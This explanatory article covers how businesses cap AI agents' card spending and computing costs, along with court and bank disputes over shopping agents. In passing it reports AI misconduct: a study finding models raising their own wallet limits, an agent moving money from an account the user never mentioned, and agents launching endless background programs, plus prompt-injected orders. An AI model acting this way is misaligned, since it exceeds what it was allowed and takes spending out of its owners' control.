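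When the merchant submits the final amount, the system replaces the reservation with that amount. If the merchant cancels, the system releases the money. It also has to release reservations that no merchant collects, or abandoned orders would gradually use up the budget.

Stripe follows most of this procedure. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, the company holds the authorized amount until the merchant collects it, the merchant cancels it, or the authorization expires, and counts both authorized and collected amounts toward a limit. But Stripe adds up spending on a "best-effort" basis, and a purchase may take up to 30 seconds to appear in the total.

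A person rarely makes several purchases in 30 seconds, but an agent could submit ten. If $50 of the monthly limit remained, ten $30 purchases might all be approved before the spending total was updated. A limit per purchase isn't affected by this delay because it doesn't depend on earlier spending, though it can't stop the agent from making many small purchases. The business can also restrict total spending by keeping little money in the balance that funds the card, because Stripe declines a purchase if the balance can't cover it.

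A business that needs an exact total can keep its own. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* describes how Stripe sends each purchase request to the business's server, which can apply the rule above and has two seconds to approve or decline. If the server doesn't answer in time, Stripe approves or declines according to a setting the business chose. Approving by default means purchases skip the business's extra check whenever its server is down, but declining by default blocks some legitimate purchases.

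### Why spending can still go over

Even an exact reservation rule controls only what the issuer authorizes, and the merchant may later charge a different amount. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, spending controls do not apply when a merchant collects an authorized payment, and the collection always succeeds. Hotels, airlines and car rental companies can collect up to 31 days after authorization.

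Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures* says that card-network rules require it to accept charges from restaurants and taxis of up to 20% more than the authorized amount. With a tip, a $100 office lunch can therefore cost $120 on a card with a $100 limit. PayPal's *MAX_CAPTURE_AMOUNT_EXCEEDED* gives a default maximum of 115% of the order, but notes that countries under PSD2, the European payment rules, prohibit merchants from charging more than the payer authorized.

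A company can allow for this by setting the limit below its real budget. If merchants may add a fraction *t* and the company can afford *B*, the limit should be no higher than:

*L* = *B* / (1 + *t*)

If merchants can add up to 20% to a purchase, an agent with a $100 budget has to be limited to $83.33 in purchases to keep the total within the budget. When merchants add nothing, the agent can't spend the remaining $16.67.

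Hotels often ask for more money through a further authorization request, which the issuer can refuse. In an example from Stripe, a hotel reserves $100 and later requests another $20 for room service. Stripe or the cardholder's company can decline the $20 and leave the original $100 in place.

A change in the exchange rate can also push a purchase over the limit. Stripe converts a foreign price into the card's currency at the card network's daily rate, but the amount is not final until the merchant collects it. Suppose the agent orders a €90 chair when a euro costs $1.10. Stripe reserves $99, which is within the limit. If the euro has risen to $1.13 by the time the shop collects the payment, the chair costs $101.70, which is over the limit.

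Some charges, which card companies call force posts, arrive without prior authorization. For example, an airline selling snacks during a flight may have no connection to the card network, so it accepts the card and submits the charge after landing. *Spend Limits*, by Lithic, states that the company's limits cannot block force posts.

A single-use card can't block force posts, which are charges a merchant submits without the issuer's approval. In an example from Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, Stripe cancels a single-use card after it pays $15. A merchant then submits a $5 force post, and network rules require Stripe to pay it, so the business has to dispute the charge to recover the money. Prepaid cards have the same weakness. Procurify's *Spending card (negative balance)* warns that force posts can take a card's balance below zero, and that some come from merchants whose original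 request the issuer declined.

A charge that arrives after a reservation expires can cause a similar problem. If a shop takes weeks to ship a $40 item, the issuer may stop reserving the $40, and the agent may spend it on something else. When the shop collects its $40, the company pays for both purchases. Lithic stops counting expired authorizations towards its limits (Lithic, 2024). Stripe also releases the money at expiry but keeps a record of how much the shop might still collect.

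Subscriptions can stay within every limit and still cost more than the owner expected. When an agent signs up for a free trial, the merchant may check the card without requesting any money, and Stripe approves such checks by default if they pass basic security tests. If the trial then becomes a $20 monthly subscription, a limit of $20 per purchase allows it to continue indefinitely, costing $240 a year. The charges may continue even after the card expires, because Stripe permits recurring charges on expired cards. To stop them, the business managing the card has to cancel it or deactivate the cardholder.

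Lithic offers a lifetime limit on a card, which can cap recurring charges. A card with a lifetime limit of $60 would cover three months of a $20 monthly subscription and then decline the fourth charge. Someone at the company would then have to decide whether to keep the service.

An issuer may also deliberately allow purchases above a limit, so that a customer's purchase isn't declined at the till over a few dollars. Highnote's *Over-Limit Transactions* describes an optional feature that approves purchases above an account's credit limit. A company that wants a strict limit on an agent's spending would need to keep this feature off.

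### Calendar months and rolling periods

An agent with a limit of $100 a month can spend $200 within minutes if the issuer counts calendar months. It can spend $100 just before midnight on 31 January and another $100 just after, because the two purchases count towards different months.

Stripe's spending-limit periods begin at midnight UTC, so in winter a New York office's agent could get its new monthly budget at 7 p.m. on the last day of the month. Stripe's guide to cards for agents says the limits cover a "rolling period", but the page on spending controls gives the exact start time, so a business should plan for calendar periods.

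A rolling limit counts back from each new purchase. For a period of length *W* and a purchase at time *t*, the rule becomes:

*S*(*t* − *W*, *t*) + *R* + *a* ≤ *L*

Here *S*(*t* − *W*, *t*) is the amount settled during the period that ends at *t*. With a rolling limit of $100 per 30 days, spending $100 on 31 January would prevent any purchase until early March. The agent could not have more than $100 of purchases authorized in any 30 days, but the manager would find it harder to predict when money will become available again, especially after many small purchases.

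Lithic uses rolling limits. Its daily limit covers the previous 24 hours, but its monthly limit covers only about the previous 25 days. Lithic's *Class SpendLimitDuration* explains that monthly bills can fall on a different day each month, so a limit covering a full month might still include the previous bill and cause Lithic to decline the new one. An agent with a $100 monthly limit could therefore spend $100 on 1 January and another $100 on 28 January. A finance department that budgets by calendar month would need to allow for $200 of spending in January.

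A company can add a daily limit to reduce how much an agent can spend around the time its monthly limit resets. If the limits are $100 per calendar month and $20 per calendar day, the agent can spend at most $40 around midnight. But it also can't buy a $60 item, even if it has spent nothing else that month.

Refunds complicate both kinds of period. Equals Money adds a refunded amount back to the card's spending limit, so an agent that returns the wrong cartridge can immediately buy the right one. Lithic stopped doing this for daily and monthly limits in 2024, though refunds still restore a lifetime limit. Restoring the budget lets an agent that repeatedly buys and returns goods make far more than $100 of purchases in a month. But if refunds don't restore it, one wrong order can use up the budget until the next period, even though the company has its money back.

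The effect of raising a limit partway through a period also varies between systems, so the owner should check it first. In an example from Equals Money, a user has spent £600 of a card's £1,000 weekly limit when the owner raises the limit to £2,000. The user can then spend another £1,400 that week, because the earlier spending still counts. A system that reset the total would allow another £2,000.

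### One budget for several agents

A company with five agents may give each a card with a $100 limit. No single agent can then spend more than $100, but the company could lose $500. If it can afford only $100 in total, the agents need a shared budget as well.

Several issuers support this. At Stripe, a limit on a cardholder covers all of that person's cards, and Wise's *Spend Limits* describes a limit on a customer's profile that all its cards share, alongside separate limits for each card. A purchase then has to satisfy two conditions. If *s*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ and *L*ᵢ are the settled amount, reservations and limit for agent *i*, and *L* is the shared limit, the system approves an amount *a* only if:

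*s*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ + *a* ≤ *L*ᵢ and Σⱼ(*s*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ) + *a* ≤ *L*

The symbol Σ means adding up the amounts for all the agents. Suppose three agents share $100 and each has its own limit of $60:

| Agent | Settled | Reserved | Left under its own limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies | $40 | $10 | $10 |
| Travel | $20 | $5 | $35 |
| Advertising | $0 | $0 | $60 |

The advertising agent asks to spend $30. Its own limit allows this, but the three agents share a $100 limit and have already spent or reserved $75. The purchase would bring the total to $105, so the system declines it. The most any of them can now spend is $25, and the supplies agent can spend only $10.

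Sharing a budget lets money go where the company needs it, but one agent's spending can also block the others' purchases. If the supplies agent places $50 of pointless orders because of a malicious page, the travel agent may be unable to buy a train ticket. The separate limits reduce this risk, but they add up to $180, so no agent is guaranteed its full $60. To guarantee each agent a share, the company would have to set individual limits that add up to no more than $100, and any money an agent didn't need would go unused.

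Fireblocks recommends a separate wallet for each agent or team of agents. An attacker who takes over one agent then can't reach the money in other wallets, and the company can cancel one agent's access without affecting the others. The total at risk is the sum of the wallet balances, plus any later top-ups.

A shared limit works only if one system tracks every purchase. If a company gives its agents both Stripe cards and a Fireblocks wallet, neither provider knows what the agents have spent through the other. The company has to divide the budget between the two providers in advance or send every request through its own server first.

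Replacing a card should not reset the spending counted against its limit, and Stripe carries a card's limit over to any replacement. But an agent that can create a new card may be able to get a new limit. Stripe lets a business authorize an agent to create both cards and cardholders. A limit on the cardholder would cover any extra cards the agent created for that cardholder, but not cards it created for a new one.

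### Who may raise the limit

A spending limit doesn't really constrain an agent that can change it. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested sometimes raised their own wallet limits. So who can change a limit matters as much as the amount, and four products for businesses handle this differently.

| Product | Limits available | Who may raise them |
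|---|---|---|
| Mercury agent cards | Per day, week or month | Only a person, in Mercury's web or mobile app |
| Stripe Issuing | Per purchase or period, by card or cardholder | Anyone, including software, with a credential that permits it |
| Fireblocks | Per payment or period, plus the wallet's balance | People the company authorizes, with two approvers recommended |
| Cloudflare Wallets, as announced | An allowance, a maximum payment and a list of permitted recipients | A person with authority over the main account |

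Mercury, which provides accounts and cards to businesses, has the strictest rule. According to Mercury's *Agent cards*, an agent can retrieve the number of a card assigned to it, but it can't raise the limit, unfreeze the card or create another agent card. The business can't switch these restrictions off. An agent may be able to create an ordinary card through Mercury's programming interface, but it can't spend with that card because it can't retrieve the number.

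Mercury says that an agent can never spend more than its limit. But its agent cards run on Mastercard's network, so the late charges that other issuers describe could presumably still push the total over. Mercury's restriction that only people can raise the limit also depends on only people using the app. An agent with a browser signed in to the owner's Mercury account might be able to raise the limit by clicking the same buttons as the owner. It is safer for the owner to keep the agent's browser signed out of that account.

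Stripe lets businesses change a card's limits at any time through its programming interface. It suggests using software to track an agent's spending and adjust the limit once spending reaches, say, 80% of the budget. A travel company could also raise a card's limit automatically when a customer books a more expensive trip. But a purchasing agent with a credential that permits such changes can raise its own limit.

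A business can prevent this by giving each agent only the permissions it needs (least privilege). Stripe's *API permissions reference* describes restricted keys, each of which allows only certain types of request. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains that agents can also have their own keys or connect through OAuth. The owner can set different permissions for real and test accounts.

These permissions may still be too broad for a program that only watches for trouble. Letting software lower a limit or freeze a card causes, at worst, a missed purchase, while letting it raise a limit puts more money at risk. In Stripe's examples, however, freezing a card and changing its limit use the same type of request, so a key that lets a monitoring program freeze a card would probably let it raise the limit too. A business could write a small program that holds the key and forwards only the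 monitoring program's requests to freeze a card or lower a limit.

Fireblocks recommends requiring two people to approve any change to the rules, so that neither a careless employee nor someone with one stolen login can widen an agent's authority alone. Getting two approvals takes longer, which could be a problem if an agent needs to make an urgent payment at the weekend. The company could let one person approve a single payment above a threshold and still require two people to approve permanent changes.

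Cloudflare also plans to separate one-time exceptions from permanent changes. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes a main wallet for a person or company and separate virtual wallets for agents. The owner of the main wallet sets each agent's cap. If an agent reaches its cap unusually fast, an authorized person can investigate and then either raise the cap or add money once. These features were still planned when Cloudflare announced the product, and customers could at first only claim a username for their wallet.

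Adding money once is usually safer than raising the monthly limit. If the office manager's agent has a $100 monthly limit and needs a $130 chair, she can add $30 for the chair and leave next month's limit at $100. If she raises the monthly limit to $130 instead, the agent can spend the extra $30 every month until someone lowers the limit.

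## How a limit on computing costs is enforced

While the office manager's agent looks for a $130 chair, it also runs up costs that aren't charged to its card. Every screenshot it sends to the model uses tokens, its machine is billed by the hour, and it may run paid searches or start other agents. Subscribers to a consumer product usually pay a fixed fee, and the provider covers these costs. A company that builds its own agents pays them itself, and a limit on the agent's card doesn't reduce them.

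Anthropic's *Pricing* gives an idea of the amounts. These are the prices in November 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the services an agent might use with it:

| Cost | Price |
|---|---|
| Input tokens (what the model reads) | $2 per million |
| Output tokens (what the model writes) | $10 per million |
| Web searches | $10 per 1,000, plus the tokens in the results |
| Machine time in a managed session | $0.08 per hour |
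| Containers for running code | $0.05 per hour, after 1,550 free hours a month |

Additional agents have no separate fee, but each one uses tokens. A managed session that worked nonstop for 30 days would cost about $58 in machine time. Anthropic doesn't charge for machine time while a session waits for its user. A company that rents an ordinary virtual machine usually pays for as long as the machine is on, and for storage even after it is turned off.

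### Setting aside the cost of one call

A shop states its price before the customer pays. The cost of a model call depends on how much the model writes, so nobody knows it until the call ends. If *I* and *O* are the numbers of input and output tokens, and *p*ᵢ and *p*ₒ their prices, the cost is:

*C* = *I* × *p*ᵢ + *O* × *p*ₒ

The company can count the input before it sends the request, and it can cap the output. Anthropic's setting for this, `max_tokens`, cuts the response off when it reaches the cap. With a cap of *M* tokens, the call can cost at most:

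*C*ₘₐₓ = *I* × *p*ᵢ + *M* × *p*ₒ

The system reserves this maximum under the same rule as for purchases, then returns whatever the call didn't use. Suppose the agent sends 50,000 tokens to Sonnet 5.5 with a cap of 8,000 tokens on the response. The system reserves $0.10 for the input and $0.08 for the output. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens, the call costs $0.11 and the system returns $0.07 to the budget.

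If only $0.15 had remained, the system could have refused the call or lowered the cap to 5,000 tokens. A low cap, however, may cut the model off halfway through an action.

Paid tools make a call's maximum cost harder to calculate. If the model searches the web during the call, the company pays for each search and for the tokens in the results. It can't count those tokens beforehand, so it has to limit the number of searches and the amount of text they return, or reserve a generous sum for both.

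### Why long tasks cost so much

A model doesn't remember earlier calls, so the agent's software normally resends the whole history at each step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens, roughly the text of a short web page. The first request contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and the 200th 400,000. For *n* steps that each add *d* tokens, the total input is:

*d* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

Over 200 steps, the agent processes 2,000 × 20,100, or 40.2 million, input tokens. At $2 per million, the input alone costs $80.40, although the agent has gathered only 400,000 tokens of material. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples this cost.

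Caching removes most of this expense. The provider keeps the part of the history it has already processed and charges less to use it again. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges $2.50 per million tokens to store new text for five minutes and $0.10 per million to reuse it. Over the 200 steps, the agent stores 0.4 million tokens for $1.00 and reuses 39.8 million for $3.98, which brings the input cost to $4.98.

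That figure assumes the agent never pauses for more than five minutes. If it asks for approval near the end of the task and the user takes ten minutes to answer, the cache expires. The next request has to store all 400,000 tokens again, which costs $1.00 instead of about $0.05. Anthropic also offers one-hour storage at $4 per million tokens.

The agent's software can also replace the old history with a summary. If it did this every 50 steps and each summary had 2,000 tokens, the same task would cost roughly $22 even without caching. But a summary may omit something important, such as the user's instruction to include delivery in the price.

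In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 programming problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code, and input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. The most expensive of the four runs usually cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem.

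A company therefore can't set a sensible limit from a single trial. Human estimates of difficulty don't help much either. Of the problems that experts thought would take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports better results from a cheap test run, which can help predict what a new task will cost. It also finds that a more careful description can substantially reduce the cost of some tasks.

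### Alerts, delayed caps and checks before each call

An alert notifies someone of spending but doesn't stop it. Google Cloud's budgets originally only sent alerts, as 武井 explains in *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ*. Google Cloud's billing reports usually take up to a day to show actual costs, and sometimes longer, so an alert based on them can arrive after an agent has run all night.

In July 2026, Google Cloud introduced a public preview of budgets that can stop spending. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the customer chooses a monthly amount for one service in one project. Google sends emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of that amount, then pauses new requests to the service. For some services, it uses quick estimates at list prices so it can act sooner than it could using billing reports. The pause still takes effect after a delay, and the customer pays for anything the service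 uses in the meantime. Google suggests setting the cap slightly below the real limit.

The cap covers Google's AI models and two services for running code, but not ordinary virtual machines or storage, which keep running and adding charges. Google lifts the cap automatically at the start of the next month, so an agent that is stuck in a loop and still sending requests can start spending again. If someone lifts the cap by hand, it won't work again that month unless they also raise the amount.

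*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide from Anthropic, describes a faster check for the company's managed agents, based on a spending limit for a single session. Anthropic adds up the cost of the session's tokens, including those used by any other agents the session starts, and between model requests it compares the total with the limit. A request that crosses the limit still finishes, so in the guide's example a session with a limit of $0.10 cost $0.12.

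Late in a long task, a single request can cost much more than two cents. Anthropic recommends allowing at least 64,000 output tokens when a model works at its highest effort settings. With a 64,000-token allowance, the last request of the 200-step task could cost up to $1.64 if the cache had expired. The limit also counts only model tokens, so it would not include the $1 charge for 100 web searches.

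A company can prevent even this overshoot by sending its model requests through its own gateway, which reserves the maximum cost of each request before forwarding it. This leaves money unused. The gateway would have to reserve $1.64 for that last step, even though the call would cost only about $0.05 if the cache was working and the model wrote just a few words. An agent with $1.50 left would have to stop, although it could probably have finished.

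| Control | What it compares with the limit | What happens at the limit | How far spending can go over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Reported costs | Someone gets a message | Without limit |
| Google Cloud's spend cap | Estimated or actual costs of one service | New requests pause | By whatever the service uses before the cap takes effect |
| Anthropic's session budget | Token costs so far | The session pauses | By the cost of the request in progress |
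| Reservation before each call | Costs so far plus the maximum for the next call | The call doesn't start | Not at all, if the maximum is right |

As with cards, a company also needs a limit shared across all its sessions. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* describes an organization-wide monthly cap for an agent that employees use in Slack channels.

### What should happen at the limit

If the software simply cuts an agent off at its limit, the company may pay for work it can't use. In Avilla's example, an agent researching a market had made eleven tool calls and written nothing when it reached its $0.10 limit. Avilla raised the limit to $5.00, and the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished the report for a total of $1.83.

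An orderly stop has four parts:

1. **Stop.** The software starts no new model calls or further agents. If a purchase is under way, it first finds out whether the shop has accepted the order.
2. **Save state.** It saves the agent's files, conversation and a list of finished steps outside the machine, or on storage that will outlast it.
3. **Release machines.** It ends background programs and shuts down the machines, including those of any further agents. It also deletes temporary storage.
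4. **Report.** It tells the owner what the agent finished, what remains and how much it spent.

When a session reaches its Anthropic budget, it keeps its files and conversation, and the charge for machine time stops. Anthropic can also notify the customer's software, which determines whether to raise the limit. Google's cap doesn't delete anything either, but the customer has to shut down the machines.

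The model needs another call to write the final report, so the company should reserve part of the budget for it. A warning at 80% of the budget, for example, lets the agent finish its current step and summarize its work. Ordinary software should still list the finished steps, because the model may be stopped before it can do so.

### Whether agents can manage a budget themselves

An agent that tracks its own costs could choose cheaper steps and finish before reaching the limit. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows the model a running count of the tokens it has left. Anthropic calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because the model may exceed the budget to complete an action.

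The count also differs from the bill because it includes each piece of text only once, however often the agent resends it. In the 200-step task, the count shown to the model would be 400,000 tokens, while the company would pay for 40.2 million, most of them at the lower cached price. The feature can help a model pace its work, but the company still needs a limit in dollars.

Telling a model what things cost reduces overspending but doesn't reliably prevent it. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 765 tasks, each with a fixed budget and invented prices for the tools. Without any cost information, GPT-4.1 mini went over budget in 65.5% of tasks. With prices and a running total in its prompt, it still went over in 32.8%. GPT-5 nano, a model that reasons before it answers, went over in 12.4%.

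When software outside the model blocked any call the agent couldn't afford, no task went over budget. The agents also solved more tasks, partly because a task that exceeded its budget counted as a failure. The team's own system, INTENT, did best. Before each paid call, it predicts the rest of the agent's plan and divides the price of each planned call by its chance of success, to allow for retries. A search that costs $0.10 and works half the time counts as $0.20. If the whole plan would cost too much, INTENT blocks the call and shows the agent why.

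GPT-4.1 mini solved 63.8% of the tasks with INTENT and 30.9% with only the prompt. But the budget covered only tool prices. INTENT used 1.7 times as many tokens as an agent with no cost information (2.4 times with GPT-5 nano), so it makes sense only when tools cost much more than tokens.

Agents are also poor at predicting what they will need. When Bai and colleagues asked models to estimate their token use before starting, the estimates correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were consistently too low. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models at every step to give a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. All five underestimated the cost more often than they overestimated it in all four test environments. On tasks that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the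 budget.

Even these late warnings have some value. Lin and colleagues replayed finished runs and found that stopping the agent the first time it declared a task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the abandoned tasks would have succeeded. The savings don't appear to account for the tokens used to ask the model at every step.

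Stopping an agent early rarely loses much, because extra spending often achieves little. In Bai and colleagues' tests, success on a given problem rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, the agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) likewise finds that a larger budget doesn't always produce better answers.

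### Loops that never end

An agent may also keep spending because its code contains a loop with nothing to stop it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for such loops without running the code. The researchers used it to search 6,549 public projects and confirmed 68 faults in 47 of them. In 65 of the 68, the loop could keep making paid model calls.

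When the model in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA returned an empty answer, the code added a message asking for a real one and called the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Each retry made the history longer, so the next one cost more.

Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed fault, but the true share is probably somewhat higher, since a comparison with other tools found seven faults that the program had missed. The study also can't show how often these loops occur in use, because the team examined the code rather than observing the agents in use.

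In all 68 faults, the repeated steps had no firm limit. Hou and colleagues recommend a maximum number of steps for each run, a cap on retries, a time limit, and a limit on the size of the history. These limits have to cover the whole loop. If an agent may make ten attempts at a task but another program restarts it after every failure, the cap doesn't limit the total number of attempts. A spending limit would eventually stop the loop too, but only after the loop had used up the budget.

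A limit on tokens doesn't control all computing costs, however. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system. The agents got caught in long conversations that used up resources, and they responded to harmless requests by starting background programs with no end condition. Such a program can run for weeks without calling a model, so a token limit won't stop it. The company also has to set a maximum running time for the machine and use software outside the machine to shut it down when the time is up.

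## What websites, banks and the law allow, and who bears a loss

Whether an agent may use a particular shop or bank depends separately on the user, the service and the law, not on the agent's spending and time limits. The user consents by letting the agent into her account. The service's terms, which are a contract with the customer, may forbid automated access or password sharing. The law determines whether the access is a crime and who can claim compensation.

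An agent can have one of these permissions without the others. If a customer sends Muse to a shop that bans agents, the agent has her permission but not the shop's. The shop can block the agent, close her account or sue for breach of contract, but breaking a website's terms is not automatically a crime. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting over that distinction since 2025.

### Amazon against Perplexity

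In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI assistant. When a user asks for something from Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store.

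In a cease-and-desist letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately hiding the agent from Amazon's systems and putting customers' data at risk. It also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for instance by not letting customers add a product to an existing delivery. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity replied that login details stay on the user's device and that Amazon cared more about showing people ads.

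Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win the CFAA claim, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. In March 2026, a district judge found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet agent entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep the agent out while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, under the judge's reasoning, a user's permission may not be enough once a website has prohibited agents.

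Perplexity appealed, arguing that it had never entered Amazon's computers because Amazon sends each page to the user's browser and Perplexity receives only what the browser passes on. Amazon's expert had conceded that Perplexity's servers send no requests directly to Amazon, according to PPC Land. Amazon answered that those servers direct the assistant, so Perplexity is responsible for the assistant's actions.

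The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that the CFAA punishes access by a person and that the assistant is a tool. On the facts before the court, the user was the person who accessed Amazon. He added that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. He also found the evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's.

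Smith limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" and the record in this case, so it does not establish a general right to use agents. Smith also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* calls the ruling the first appellate decision on how computer-access laws apply to AI agents, and predicts that websites will rely more on their terms and on technical barriers.

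On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, as Yona recounts. A software industry association supported the request, warning that the ruling left great uncertainty about when a company is responsible for its agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

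Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reports that on 1 December a federal judge cut some of the amended claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon must still prove those claims, and no court has made a final ruling on whether Perplexity broke the law.

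Agents with their own cloud computers may be in a weaker legal position than Comet. Comet loads pages on the user's machine, while Muse's browser runs in a data centre and contacts the shop from there. A shop that sued Meta could therefore argue that Meta's computers had accessed its own. Meta could reply that the user directed the visit and the cloud machine was her tool. The August ruling doesn't settle this, because Smith left open whether a company could control an assistant closely enough to be the one gaining access.

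Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' logins. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app brings its own customers, while Muse uses the shopper's existing Amazon account. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Blaze (2026) notes that Amazon directs shoppers to its own Alexa tool, and that Kohl's and United Airlines have also blocked outside agents.

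### What the banks found in October

On 22 October 2026, Axios reported that US banks had detected AI agents in customers' accounts. Many of these customers had given the agents their usernames and passwords. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* reported that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the customer. Reuters separately confirmed that major banks were blocking agents.

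Two IBTimes UK articles, *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* and *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, show that the restrictions differ.

| Company | What it restricts | What it allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks third-party agents from its platforms | No alternative reported |
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks outside agents that use customers' banking logins | Is developing safeguards |
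| Bank of America | Restricts agents' access to accounts | Is working on rules for liability and on human authorization of payments |
| Citi | Bars third-party agents from logging in or making transactions | Read-only access through approved providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorized agents, including Muse | Plans connections that can read balances but not move money |

Axios also named Wells Fargo among the banks responding to the risk. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reports that Wells Fargo and JPMorgan are changing their customer agreements to clarify liability and restrict automated access.

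None of the reports established that a customer had lost money. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, and Schwab's chief executive put blocked attempts by major agents at "tens and twenties" a week. Banks also can't easily tell whether an agent acted on its own, because they see the transaction but not any conversation in which the customer asked for it. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that a banking source told Reuters the use of a login the customer had shared could not automatically be called unauthorized. The Blaze cites an Axios reporter's more serious claim to CBS News that some agents seemed to have entered accounts without permission.

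Banks can argue that agents are a security risk even without pointing to a wave of thefts. If an agent logs in as the customer, the bank can't easily distinguish it from her or from a thief with her password. An agent may also do more than the customer asked, even when no thief is involved. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy something with a card that has no credit left. The agent covers the purchase by moving money from another account that the user never mentioned.

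David Sacks, a technology investor, argues that most of the reported activity is customers sharing their logins so that agents can act for them, which may break a bank's rules but is not a cyberattack. He wants banks to support connections that customers can grant, limit and revoke, such as the one American Express has in Muse. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* says agents should have to ask before every payment, but objects to banks choosing which tools customers may use. Banks have a financial stake in that choice because an agent could move idle cash to whichever account pays the most interest, and banks rely on idle deposits as a cheap source of funds.

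Read-only access is a compromise that several banks already offer. The customer approves a connection that shows balances and transactions but blocks transfers. An agent could then find forgotten subscriptions or plan a budget, but not pay a bill. Prompt injection could still make it leak the customer's financial history. Sacks considers read-only access a sensible interim step and agrees that full access with the customer's own login carries a different level of risk.

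UK and EU banks have less freedom to block outside software. Under PSD2 and the UK rules based on it, customers may use authorized companies to read their payment accounts and start payments from them. Those companies must identify themselves to the bank. An agent's provider could obtain authorization or work through a company that has it, but a bank does not have to admit an agent that logs in as the customer without that authorization.

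### The payment rules an agent inherits

The two main US federal rules on who bears the loss when money goes missing are Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, and Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. The UK's main rules are in the Payment Services Regulations 2017.

| | US credit card | US debit card or bank account | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
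| The customer's share of an unauthorized payment | At most $50, and nothing if the thief used only the card's details online | At most $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning of it, then up to $500, and possibly more if she doesn't report a transfer within 60 days of the statement | Usually at most £35, but the whole loss if she was fraudulent or grossly negligent |
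| During the dispute | She can withhold the disputed amount | The bank normally has 10 business days to investigate, or longer if it credits the money provisionally | The bank normally has to refund her by the end of the next business day |
| Goods that never arrive | She can dispute the charge as a billing error | Regulation E does not cover this, but the card network's rules may | The credit card issuer shares the seller's liability if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000 |

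In all three columns, the first row applies only if the payment was unauthorized. Under Regulation Z, that means the person who used the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Under Regulation E, the person must have lacked actual authority, but transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave a card, code or other means of access count as authorized until the customer tells the bank they no longer are.

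Neither definition mentions AI agents, and the customer could bear the loss whether a court focuses on the agent or on the company that runs it. If the court treats the agent as her tool, as Smith did under the CFAA, its payments may count as her own. If the court focuses on the company, Regulation E's exception may apply because she gave the company access.

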